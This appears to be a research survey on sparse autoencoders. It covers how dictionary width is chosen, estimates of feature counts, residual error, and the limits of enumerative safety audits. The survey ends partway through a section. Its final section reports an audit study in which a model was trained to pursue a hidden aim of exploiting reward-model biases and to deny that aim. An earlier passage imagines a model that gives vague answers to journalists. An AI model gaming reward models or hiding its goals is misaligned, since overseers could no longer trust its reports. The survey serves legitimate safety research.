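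In 2022, researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture tried to estimate the number of features directly. Their paper, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, starts with artificial data built from twice as many known directions as dimensions. Dictionaries from one to eight times the true size recovered almost all the directions. Latents almost never died until they outnumbered the true directions, which suggests choosing a dictionary's size by widening it until some latents die.

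The researchers then tried this on a six-layer language model whose residual stream has 256 dimensions. No latents died even in the largest dictionary, so they suggested, very tentatively, that the model had more than 100,000 features.

One of them later regretted publishing the number, because many readers had taken it too seriously. The same researcher also reported that the team had mistakenly divided the sparsity penalty by the number of latents during training, so the penalty weakened as dictionaries grew. In the artificial data, latents died when either the penalty or the dictionary was too large. The weak penalty may therefore explain why none died in the real model.

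Other training choices affect the number of dead latents just as much. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a dictionary for a physics model had 286 dead latents. Adding a loss term that revives inactive latents reduced this number to zero and barely changed the reconstruction. If we judged width by counting dead latents, we would conclude that the dictionary was too wide without this term but not with it.

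The number of live latents, meaning those that are ever active, may also keep rising as the dictionary grows. *ELROND* (2026) studies an image generator's representation of monsters, using the same 50,000 training examples at every width. As the dictionary grew from 2,048 latents to 65,536, the number of live latents rose from 1,497 to 9,228, or about 1.4-fold per doubling. The researchers chose the smallest dictionary because it left the least capacity unused. That is a reasonable way to save computation, but it doesn't estimate how many features there are.

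### Agreement between dictionaries of different sizes

Conjecture also proposed comparing dictionaries of different sizes. The comparison takes each latent in the smaller dictionary, finds its highest cosine similarity to any latent in the larger one, and averages these values. The argument is that there are many incorrect dictionaries but only one correct one. If the smaller dictionary is too small, it should contain mixtures of features that the larger one lacks. If it is too large, its spare latents should have no close match in the larger one. Agreement should therefore peak when the smaller dictionary is the right size.

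The method worked on the artificial data. In the language model, agreement was low at every size, and the researchers couldn't tell whether it had peaked. A third method, which looks for settings where the loss barely changes, was also inconclusive.

The same team tried again in 2023 with a tiny language model. They reported in *a small update to the sparse coding interim research report* that the artificial and real results now looked much more alike. *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*, also from 2023, used agreement between two dictionaries to pick out credible features in Pythia-70M and included a guess at how many more there might be.

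| Source | Dimensions | Estimated features | Features per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | 256 | Over 100,000 | Over 390 |
| *a small update to the sparse coding interim research report* | 64 | 512 to 1,024 | 8 to 16 |
| *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders* | 2,048 | 8,000 to 16,000 | 4 to 8 |

The last column spans a hundredfold range, which is too wide to be useful even allowing for differences between the models. The researcher who made the Pythia-70M estimate later trained more dictionaries and found meaningful latents that appeared in only one of them, so a latent without a match isn't necessarily surplus.

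If Peng and colleagues' recovery principle is right, a dictionary that is far too small contains mainly the most common features. Larger dictionaries contain them too, so agreement can be high long before the dictionary is large enough. Agreement can also fall at large widths because training becomes less repeatable. In Peng and colleagues' Gemini dictionaries, persistence was higher at 4,096 latents than at 512 or 32,768, so the rule, taken literally, would favour 4,096.

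### The shortest description

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a code for sending activations to someone else. For each token, the sender transmits which latents are active and how strongly, and the receiver uses the dictionary to rebuild the vector. The best dictionary is the one that needs the fewest bits for a given reconstruction error. With D latents, of which L0 are active, the cost per token is at most about

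L0 × (B + log₂ D)

where B is the number of bits for each activation's strength and log₂ D is the number needed to identify the latent.

For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, and 7 bits of precision, this gives 1,405 bits. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Only one latent would be active at a time, but identifying it would take about 2,000 bits. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits, which doesn't follow from their formula.) The SAE needs the fewest bits of the three, though the comparison is biased in its favor because its reconstruction is imperfect.

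The formula implies a rule for when to stop widening the dictionary. Doubling the width adds one bit for every active latent. For the GPT-2 SAE, growing from 25,000 latents to 50,000 is worthwhile only if the wider dictionary reaches the same error with at most 62 active latents instead of 65. The bits needed to send the dictionary itself don't count, because it is sent only once and they become negligible with enough data.

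Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the idea to feature splitting with two features, A and B, each either present or absent. A dictionary can have one latent for each. Alternatively, it can have three latents, for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-latent dictionary always has fewer latents active on average, so a sparsity penalty that counts active latents favours it. Description length doesn't always favour it. If each latent has its own code, a latent that is active with probability p costs

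H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per input. Suppose A and B are each present on 10% of inputs.

| Inputs with both | Correlation | Active latents: two-latent / three-latent dictionary | Bits: two-latent / three-latent dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.938 / 0.954 |
| 5% | 0.44 | 0.20 / 0.15 | 0.938 / 0.859 |

The boundary is at a correlation of about 0.16. Below it, two latents give the shorter description, and above it three do.

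Such a boundary is more principled than a preference for sparsity, but it depends on how often A and B occur together in the text, not on how the model represents them. It also depends on coding each latent separately. A code that used the correlation between latents would need the same number of bits for either dictionary, since both carry the same information. Ayonrinde and colleagues require separate codes so that people can understand each latent without considering the others, which is a good reason but one based on the needs of the description's reader.

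Judged by description length, the best SAE trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, learned pen strokes. Narrower SAEs with equal reconstruction error learned small fragments of digits, and wider ones learned something close to whole digits. This result on images is encouraging, but the GPT-2 calculation compares only one SAE with two extremes, so it doesn't give a best width for a language model. The researcher must also choose the acceptable error, and a stricter choice can change the best width.

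### Comparing with a random network

Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than the corresponding factor from random data. The nearest equivalent for SAEs is to train a dictionary on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. They then trained SAEs on both the trained and the randomized models, had a language model describe a sample of latents, and tested how well the descriptions predicted which tokens activated those latents.

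In many settings, especially in larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. Reconstruction was often similar too. The results held in a smaller model with dictionaries 16 to 128 times the width of the activations.

Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which the model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding. Descriptions of the resulting latents predicted their activity little better than chance. This control resembles Horn's random data, which contain no underlying correlations. A stopping rule is hard to build because the two baselines would give very different counts. By the same measure, many latents from a trained model would beat the noise control, but few would clearly beat those from a network with random weights.

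A network with random weights is a stricter baseline because text is already sparse. Each word is absent from most positions, and a random network passes on information about which word it received. An SAE can turn that information into latents that are easy to describe. A rule that excluded all such latents would remove too much, since a trained model must also represent which word it received.

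Another measure might better separate trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, whereas latents from trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Latents also reappeared far less often across training runs when Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-2 random weights. But Heap and colleagues use random networks to test evaluation metrics, not to select a width.

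### Knockoffs

For almost any outcome, a large dictionary will contain some latents that correlate with it by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with knockoffs, artificial variables that imitate the correlations among the latents but have no link of their own to the outcome. If a latent predicts the outcome no better than its knockoff does, there is little reason to think its link to the outcome is real.

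Enkhbayar started with a dictionary of 32,768 latents for Pythia-70M, kept the 512 most active, and made a knockoff of each. A classifier then used all 1,024 variables to predict whether 4,096 sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. Each latent's score is

W = |β| − |β̃|

where β is the classifier's weight on the latent and β̃ its weight on the knockoff. For a useless latent, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are flukes. Enkhbayar set the threshold so that the estimated share of false discoveries was at most 10%, and 129 latents passed. With that many selected, no more than 11 can have had equally strong negative scores.

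The 10% limit holds on average over repetitions, so a single set of 129 can exceed it. The limit also depends on a good model of how the latents vary together. Enkhbayar used a Gaussian model, which poorly fits latents that are zero on most inputs.

Enkhbayar's method selects latents for one labelled task from an existing dictionary. A latent for French text or computer code could be an excellent feature without indicating whether a film review is positive, so Enkhbayar goes too far in concluding that about three-quarters of the latents examined are noise or spurious correlations. To count all of a model's features this way, a researcher would need a label for every property the model represents, and the SAE was meant to provide the list of those properties.

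### How many latents should be active

Researchers usually treat sparsity as a trade-off and report results for several values of L0. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that L0 has a correct value. They built artificial data from 50 perpendicular features with correlated activity, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE that allowed 11 active latents learned the features exactly. With 5, every latent mixed several features. With 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were still correct.

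Reconstruction error doesn't reveal the problem. With only 5 active latents allowed, the SAE with mixed latents had an error of 2.73, while one with the true directions had an error of 4.88. Mixed latents reconstruct better because combining features that often occur together in one latent makes up for having too few active latents.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore instead project each input onto every latent's direction and sort the projections from largest to smallest. Far down the list, past any latent that should be active, the projections should be close to zero. If latents mix features, unrelated inputs will project onto them more strongly. The best L0 is the one that makes the projections far down the list smallest, which was 11 in the artificial data.

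For dictionaries of about 32,000 latents on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the test gave an L0 of 200 to 250. Dictionaries in the same range also performed best on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks, which provides some independent support. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, often below 50.

This may estimate a property of the model, the number of features typically active at once. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't establish how the best L0 changes with the dictionary's width, and they expect it to depend on the training text. If the best L0 stayed near 225 as the dictionary grew from 32,000 latents to 64,000 and 128,000, that would be good evidence that it is a property of the model, but if it kept rising, it would be at least partly a property of the dictionary.

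Even the correct L0 wouldn't give the total number of features. The average number active equals the total multiplied by their average frequency, so

total = L0 / average frequency

If 225 features are active at a time, the model has 225,000 features if the average feature is active on one token in a thousand, and 225 million if it is active on one in a million. A researcher can't get this average frequency from the dictionary, because the average frequency of its latents is L0 (the average number active per token) divided by the width the researcher chose.

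### Models with an unlimited number of factors

Bayesian statisticians can avoid fixing the number of factors in advance. In 2005, Thomas Griffiths and Zoubin Ghahramani introduced the Indian buffet process, a probability model in which each data point is a customer and each feature is a dish. The first customer takes a random number of dishes, α on average. Customer n takes each earlier dish with a probability equal to the share m/n, where m is the number of previous customers who took it, and then tries α/n new dishes on average. There is no limit on the number of dishes, but any finite dataset uses only finitely many. After n customers, the expected total is

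α(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) ≈ α(ln n + 0.58)

This assumption is strong. With 50 features active per token and 8 billion tokens, the expected total is about 1,170 features before anyone looks at the activations. Ten times as much text adds only 115 more. By contrast, Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary has about 12 million live latents. Other versions of the process let the number grow as a power of n, but the analyst has to choose or estimate that power. In all these versions, the expected number of features keeps rising with more data, so they describe how many features have appeared so far, not how many a model has altogether.

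A large sample doesn't always correct a bad assumption, either. In 2013, Jeffrey Miller and Matthew Harrison proved that the estimated number of clusters in a related Bayesian clustering model can fail to converge to the true number even with unlimited data. The best-known uses of unbounded factor models are on image patches and gene activity, with datasets much smaller than the billions of activation vectors used to train SAEs.

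*Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) considers a more practical Bayesian idea. A variational SAE adds noise to its latents, which blurs the differences between nearly identical ones first. The researcher controls the level of detail with β, the weight on one term of the loss, in the hope that this is more direct than changing the width. But the researcher still has to choose β, and therefore how fine the features should be.

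### Performance on a task

A researcher with a specific use in mind can choose the width that works best for it. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, tested this for unlearning, or making a model lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest. They taught four models facts about fictional authors, then suppressed the latents most specific to one author. They measured selectivity, the damage to predictions about that author divided by the damage to predictions about the other authors.

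| Width | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| 16K | 2.17 | 2.62 | 4.32 | 4.35 |
| 64K | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

GPT-2 Small did best with the smallest dictionary. The other three models did best with the largest, so their best width is probably at least 64K. The comparison isn't entirely even, because Hatua and colleagues suppressed the same numbers of latents at every width. The largest number, 500, is 12% of a 4K dictionary but less than 1% of a 64K one.

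The best width can also differ between two goals on the same data. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) explains a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. The explanations scored highest for faithfulness to the model's predictions with 640 latents, and highest for matching clinically relevant parts of the record with 1,280. A hospital that cares more about one goal can reasonably choose the width that scores best on it, but neither width is the number of features in the model.

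### Decomposing weights instead of activations

Parameter decomposition looks for a model's parts in its weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that the weights are a natural place to look for mechanisms if training writes them there. An early version required the researcher to specify how many parts are active on each input, but this number is usually unknown, as *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) notes. Later versions learn this number.

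The most developed version is VPD, which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents, plus a small remainder:

W ≈ Σ uᵢvᵢᵀ

Each subcomponent reads one direction, vᵢ, from its input and writes another, uᵢ, to its output. A second network estimates which subcomponents the model needs at each token. Training reduces the number of needed subcomponents while keeping the model's output the same.

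Most importantly, the output must stay the same no matter which unneeded subcomponents are on or off. Training tests this with random combinations and with combinations chosen to change the output as much as possible.

This requirement discourages splitting. Suppose the model has one mechanism for closing brackets, and a decomposition replaces it with two copies, one for round brackets and one for square ones. On round brackets, the square copy counts as unneeded, so training will sometimes leave it on. The output is then too strong because both copies act. Halving each copy's strength would make the output too weak whenever only one was on.

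Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by varying the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the 38,912 in their main run. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and accuracy stayed roughly constant. For comparison, they trained transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate a layer's computation. Nearly all of a transcoder's latents were in use whether it had 4,000 or 32,000. They report the same pattern for subcomponents in every model they have decomposed, including toy models whose mechanisms they knew in advance.

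None of the SAE rules above has given a count that stays this steady as capacity grows. The count still depends on other choices:

- It depends on the cutoff. The figure of 6,500 to 7,000 counts subcomponents that activate at least once per million tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues instead count those with an average importance above one in a million, the main run has 9,972.
- It depends on the penalties. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that if the penalty on frequently used subcomponents is too weak, there tend to be fewer of them, each doing several jobs.
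- Some subcomponents labelled as unneeded do matter. A 20-step search for harmful combinations changed the model's output moderately, but a 320-step search changed it drastically.

The decomposition also loses some of the model's ability. With only the needed subcomponents switched on, it predicts about as well as the original model did after 12% of its training.

Subcomponents aren't features either. Each belongs to a single weight matrix, while a mechanism may involve several. Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents into mechanisms with a method that requires a setting to balance the number of groups against their complexity, but they didn't tune that setting carefully. Even a reliable count of mechanisms could differ from the number of features, since a mechanism might handle many features, each of which might also feed many other mechanisms.

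### Which rules estimate something about the model

Task performance and description length are sound ways to choose a width for a purpose, if the researcher states that purpose or the acceptable error. Knockoffs are also useful, but for selecting latents rather than a width. The location of an elbow and the width at which dead latents first appear depend mostly on the range of widths tested and the training method.

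The correct L0 and the number of subcomponents in use are the best candidates for properties of the model, though neither estimates the total number of features. The correct L0 concerns how many features are active at once, and nobody has shown that it stays the same at other widths. Researchers have shown this for the number of subcomponents in use, but only in small models and with fixed penalties.

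| Rule | What it optimises | Main assumption | Result on real networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elbow | Reconstruction error | The curve has a real bend | Depends on the widths tested |
| Dead latents | Use of the dictionary | Surplus latents die | Depends on training |
| Agreement between sizes | Similarity of latents | Only the right size gives the best match | No clear peak; guesses from 512 to over 100,000 |
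| Description length | Bits per input | Separate codes and a fixed error | No best width yet for a language model |
| Random network | Advantage over untrained weights | The chosen score detects learning | No width |
| Knockoffs | Discoveries at a limited false rate | A label and a good model of the latents | 129 of 512 latents for sentiment |
| Correct sparsity | Small projections from unrelated inputs | The dictionary is wide enough | 200 to 250 active latents in one layer |
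| Unlimited factors | Probability under a Bayesian model | A law for how features accumulate | Finite, but grows with the data |
| Task performance | Score on the task | The task reflects the purpose | Varies with the task and model |
| Parameter decomposition | Few needed subcomponents | Suitable penalties and cutoff | 6,500 to 10,000 subcomponents in one small model |

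## How much does a dictionary leave out?

None of the rules for choosing a width gives the total number of features, but researchers can still look for what a particular dictionary leaves out. They have searched for latents that match known concepts and studied the part of the activations that SAEs fail to reconstruct.

### Concepts without a latent

Templeton and colleagues checked whether their largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, which has about 12 million live latents, contains one for each London borough. Sonnet can list all the boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. For each borough, the researchers gave Sonnet a short prompt and took the five latents that activated most strongly on the last token. Sonnet then described what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any of the descriptions was specific to that borough. They found latents for only about 60%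 of the boroughs.

This search could miss a latent that ranked sixth. A concept without its own latent may also be present in the reconstruction, because several broader latents can identify it together. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City.

Templeton and colleagues then tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables). Common concepts were much more likely than rare ones to have a latent. The chance was about 50% when a concept's frequency in the text was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents. This held for all three dictionaries, so a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would probably need a dictionary with about a billion live latents, about 80 times as many as in their largest one.

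The frequencies are rough because the researchers counted them by searching the text for each name, so the verb "lead" was counted as the metal. They also trained the SAEs on text much like Sonnet's training data, so a rare concept might lack a latent because the SAE's training data had too few examples of it, or because Sonnet never learned a feature for it.

Templeton and colleagues did not estimate the total number of features and wondered whether "all the features" is the right way to frame the problem. They thought it likely that they had found "orders of magnitude" too few features, and that getting every feature in every layer with their method would take much more computation than training Sonnet did.

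### The constant in the scaling law

Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error falls with dictionary width N roughly as

error = a·N^−b + e

where e is a constant that remains however large N becomes. They hadn't expected to need this constant, but it made the fit substantially better. For GPT-4 it depends on k, the number of latents that may be active at once. Their formula puts it at about 20% of the variance for k = 32, 18% for k = 128 and 16% for k = 512. A separate fit of error against training compute has a constant of 9%.

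*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* suggests that activations may contain some unstructured noise, which an SAE can hardly compress. The paper tests this by training SAEs on pure Gaussian noise. Their error fell in proportion to N^−0.04, where N is the SAE's width, compared with N^−0.26 for activations from GPT-2 small. Doubling the width therefore removes about 16% of the error on GPT-2 but less than 3% on noise. Error that shrinks as slowly as it does on noise is hard to distinguish from a constant over the widths that are practical to test, so the constant e may not be a true floor.

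Gao and colleagues also measured how much the missing part matters to GPT-4. When they replaced its activations with reconstructions from their SAE of 16 million latents, its predictions were about as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. By another common measure, the same SAE preserves 98.2% of GPT-4's performance. But that measure compares the damage with the damage from setting all the activations to zero, which is so destructive that almost any reconstruction scores well.

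### What the remaining error contains

Researchers call the part of the activations that SAEs don't explain "dark matter". Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, split it in two. They subtracted the SAE's reconstruction from each activation vector to get the error vector, then fitted a linear regression to predict the error from the original activations. The part the regression predicts is the linear error, and the rest is the nonlinear error.

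Much of the error was predictable. Across SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, the regression explained between 15% and 72% of the error vector, and a similar regression explained 70% to 95% of the variation in its squared length. Engels and colleagues summarise the first result as "about half". That figure averages over coordinates without weighting them by their variance, so it isn't exactly half of the total error.

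For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents, they fitted the share of variance that an SAE of width W leaves unexplained as

0.186 + 2.708·W^−0.317

The nonlinear error stayed near 12.2% of the variance at every width. Engels and colleagues therefore attribute the part that shrinks with width to features the SAE hasn't learned yet. The table shows what their fit implies.

| Width | Total unexplained | Features not yet learned | Lasting linear error | Nonlinear error |
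|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31.1% | 12.5% | 6.4% | 12.2% |
| 131,072 | 25.1% | 6.5% | 6.4% | 12.2% |
| 1,048,576 | 21.9% | 3.3% | 6.4% | 12.2% |

On this account, a dictionary much wider than a million latents could explain at most another 3.3% of the variance. A very large number of rare features could account for that 3.3%, so many may still be missing. This limit also depends on the nonlinear error staying flat at widths that nobody has tested.

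The lasting linear error may come from a dense component of the activations, one that isn't a sum of only a few directions. The nonlinear error is harder to explain. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each kind of error, the one trained on nonlinear error had less interpretable latents and left slightly more of the variance unexplained (59%, compared with 54% for linear error). Both kinds of error worsened the model's predictions in proportion to their size. Larger and smaller SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens.

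Some of what a general dictionary leaves out is specific to a subject. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares general-purpose SAEs for Gemma 2 9B with SAEs trained only on clinical text. The clinical SAEs had smaller errors on clinical text, and a linear regression could predict less of the error that remained. This suggests the general SAEs missed medical features that a dictionary of ordinary size can represent if it doesn't also have to cover other subjects.

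### When one direction dominates the variance

An SAE can explain nearly all the variance and still miss a great deal. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten language models in which a few activations are enormous, often at the first token of a text. As a result, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lies along a single direction, the first principal component. SAEs reconstruct this direction almost perfectly. If w is its share of the variance, then

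total unexplained ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained share of everything else

For GPT-2, w is 0.97, so an SAE that misses 14% of the variance not counted in w leaves only 0.4% of the total unexplained. Across the models that Delisle and Tan tested, the SAEs missed between 12% and 33% of this variance. The highest figure was for Qwen-2.5-7B, where the SAEs still explained 99.96% of the total variance. The dictionaries were small, with four latents per dimension, so larger ones would probably do better.

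They also removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards. This cut the hidden error for Qwen by about a third, to 22%, but by less than 5% in the other models they tested. Leaving out the first token of each text reduces the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but Qwen's stays at 99.7%.

Variance is also a poor guide to what the model uses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an SAE with 593 latents clustered around one high-variance direction. Changing that direction after the first token barely affected the model's output, and an SAE trained to preserve the output used only two latents for that direction.

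The same survey reports an experiment in which one component accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance in a concept's representation but had most of the effect on the model's answers. When researchers replaced this component with that of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they replaced everything else instead. An SAE that explains more than 90% of the variance could therefore miss what matters most for an answer, while one that leaves 20% unexplained could lose little of importance.

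### Coverage by activity and by count

A dictionary's coverage can mean the share of features it contains, or the share of feature activity those features account for, counting a feature each time it is active. The two shares can be very different.

Suppose a model has a billion features, and the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−1.5. A dictionary of the million most common features contains 0.1% of the features but accounts for 99.93% of all activity. The 99.93% figure depends heavily on the exponent.

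| Frequency proportional to | Share of features | Share of activity |
|---|---|---|
| i^−1.5 | 0.1% | 99.93% |
| i^−1.2 | 0.1% | 95.7% |
| i^−1 | 0.1% | 68% |

Even in the first row, the missing features aren't rare as a group. If the most common feature is active on every token, at least one of the 999 million missing features is active on about one token in 500. Most of them are extremely rare individually, and the billionth most common feature would be active on about one token in 32 trillion.

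The borough test measures the share of concepts in one small family that have a latent. Variance explained gives more weight to features that activate often or strongly. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance, which is close to the 60% of boroughs with a latent only by coincidence. Converting a share of variance into a share of features requires knowing how common and how strong the missing features are.

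### Predicting what hasn't appeared yet

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species an expedition has missed. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, adapt a classic method to data in which each observation can have several features at once. If K₁ is the number of features that appear in exactly one of n observations, the expected number of new features in the next observation is about

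K₁ / n

Features seen only once are the best evidence about features that are nearly as rare but haven't appeared yet. If 2,000 features have appeared exactly once in a million tokens, the next token should add 0.002 new features on average, a rate of one every 500 tokens. Ayed and colleagues prove that the error of this estimate shrinks about as fast as any method allows.

The estimate is about the next observation and can't be converted into a total number of unseen features. A rate of 0.002 could come from 2,000 unseen features that each occur once in a million tokens, or from two million that each occur once in a billion.

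Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, distinguishes this problem from predicting how many new species a longer search will find, and from estimating how many exist. For a second sample as large as the first, a standard prediction is the number of species seen once, minus the number seen twice, plus the number seen three times, and so on. Predictions are also possible for somewhat larger second samples. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) tests these on *Hamlet*, which has 31,999 words, 4,804 of them distinct. A random 20% of the play was enough to predict accurately how many distinct words the whole play contains.

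The limit on such predictions, measured in multiples of the original sample, grows with the logarithm of the sample size, so squaring the sample size only doubles the limit. To predict further, statisticians have to assume a pattern such as a power law. Eriksson then estimates the exponent by dividing the number of species seen exactly once by the total number seen. If 3,000 of 10,000 species have appeared exactly once, the exponent is 0.3, and ten times as much data should raise the number seen to about 20,000. Another tenfold increase would double the number again, and under this assumption it never levels off.

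A more basic obstacle to using these methods on an SAE is that its list of latents is fixed after training. Counting the latents that have activated only once can show how many others in the same dictionary have yet to activate, but a feature without a latent will never appear, however much text the researcher runs. To estimate what the dictionary leaves out, a researcher has to compare separately trained dictionaries.

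### Capture-recapture

*Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) describes how biologists estimate a population from two samples. They catch n₁ animals, tag and release them, then catch n₂ animals and count how many, m, have tags. The simplest estimate of the population is

N = n₁n₂ / m

If biologists tag 100 fish in a lake and 20 of the next 100 they catch have tags, the lake has about 500 fish. The same method estimates the total number of features from two SAEs of equal width by dividing the width by the share of latents that match. The table shows this estimate for the repeated training runs from earlier sections, as an illustration only.

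| Source | Model | Width | Share matched | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 75% | 21,800 |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% | 78,000 |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | 30% | 437,000 |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 512 | 92% | 558 |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 4,096 | 87% | 4,700 |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 32,768 | 54% | 60,100 |

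The first three rows come from different models and two different matching rules, so they can't be compared directly. The last three come from a single model, and their estimates grow about a hundredfold as the dictionary width grows 64-fold. The estimate of 4,700 can't be the total number of recoverable directions, because the two SAEs with 32,768 latents have 17,856 matching pairs. The widest of the three dictionaries also allowed twice as many active latents, which may account for some of the increase but hardly all of it.

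Unequal frequency biases the estimate downwards. The formula assumes that every animal is equally easy to catch, but SAEs find common features far more reliably than rare ones. Suppose a model has 10,000 common features that each run finds with probability 0.9, and 90,000 rare ones that it finds with probability 0.01. Each run then finds about 9,900 features, and two runs share about 8,109. The estimate is 12,100, although the true number is 100,000. In general, the estimate is approximately

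true number / (1 + c²)

where c is the standard deviation of the probabilities divided by their mean. In the extreme case, every run finds exactly the most common features that fit in the dictionary. The runs then agree perfectly, and the estimate equals the width, whatever the true number is.

Splitting biases the estimate upwards. Suppose a model has 1,000 features, and every run finds 900 of them identically but divides each of the other 100 into ten latents in its own way. Each SAE then has 1,900 latents, of which 900 match, and the estimate is about 4,000. Delisle and Tan found a real case in which their SAEs used between 38 and 106 latents, depending on the model, to reconstruct the dominant direction. Almost none of these latents had a match in another run, so capture-recapture would count that single direction as dozens of features.

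*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) finds a similar bias when it applies these methods to short pieces of text. Under a strict rule for grouping similar pieces, nearly every piece counted as a new species, so the number of species seemed unlimited. A strict threshold for matching latents would have the same effect.

Paulo and Belrose's nine runs on Pythia-160M provide a check on the estimate of 78,000. The 35% of latents with no match in any other run total roughly 103,000, already more than the estimate. By the Good-Turing formula, with each run as one observation, a tenth run would add about 11,500 new latents. The estimate is therefore too low even as a count of the different latents that training can produce. But there could be far more of these latents than features, since the same region of activation space can be divided in many ways. Researchers can't correct for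 the two biases without knowing how common the unseen features are and how much splitting has occurred.

The relation between L0 and average frequency gives a firmer limit on the number of features above a chosen frequency. If 225 features are active at once, as in the earlier example, at most 225 million features can each be active on at least one token in a million. The true number could be much smaller, and the relation gives no limit without a minimum frequency.

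## What can a safety audit claim to have covered?

The most ambitious use of a dictionary would be to list every feature of a model and check that none is dangerous, a hope researchers call enumerative safety. Olah (2023) explains its appeal in *Interpretability Dreams*. Developers would like to say that a model will never lie, but ordinary tests measure average performance on chosen inputs, and "never" also covers inputs unlike any in the test. Nobody can try every input, but a complete set of features would give auditors a finite list to check, which Olah calls "a hook to enumerate over". He describes the idea as vague and highly speculative.

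### What enumerative safety assumes

A safety audit can claim to have covered all of a model's features only if its list of features is complete. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had latents for only about 60% of London boroughs, and auditors have no agreed rule for deciding how large a dictionary needs to be.

The labels also have to be right. That dictionary has about 12 million live latents, so even if 99.9% of the labels were correct, about 12,000 would be wrong. Looking at texts that activate a latent doesn't reveal the gaps that absorption leaves. A latent labelled "deceiving the user" might fail to activate on one kind of deceit because a narrower latent activates instead.

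Checking features one at a time also works only if danger is visible in single features. Suppose a model has a feature for "the user is a journalist" and another for "give a vague answer". Each is harmless alone, but a model that becomes vague whenever it detects a journalist is not, and neither feature's entry in the list would show that the two are connected. An auditor could check pairs of latents, but 12 million latents form about 72 trillion pairs. Olah hopes that features come in families, such as "token X in language Y", which people could check together. That would shorten the work, but any features missing from the list would still be missing.

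Even a complete list of features would not show whether a model is dangerous, because nearly every capable model will have features that sound dangerous. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception, bias and dangerous weapons in Claude 3 Sonnet, and warned against reading much into their existence. A model needs some representation of lying to summarise a spy novel, for example. To tell whether the model itself lies, an auditor has to find out when the feature is active and what the model then does. That requires running the model on a sample of inputs, which listing the features was supposed to make unnecessary.

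### An audit with a known answer

Researchers can test an audit by planting a problem in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). To plant the problem, they first trained a language model on documents they had written about 52 invented biases of reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. One such bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the language model to exploit most of these biases but held out five.

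The model exploited the held-out biases too. It had apparently learned a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly, not just separate habits. Marks and colleagues also trained it not to admit to this aim.

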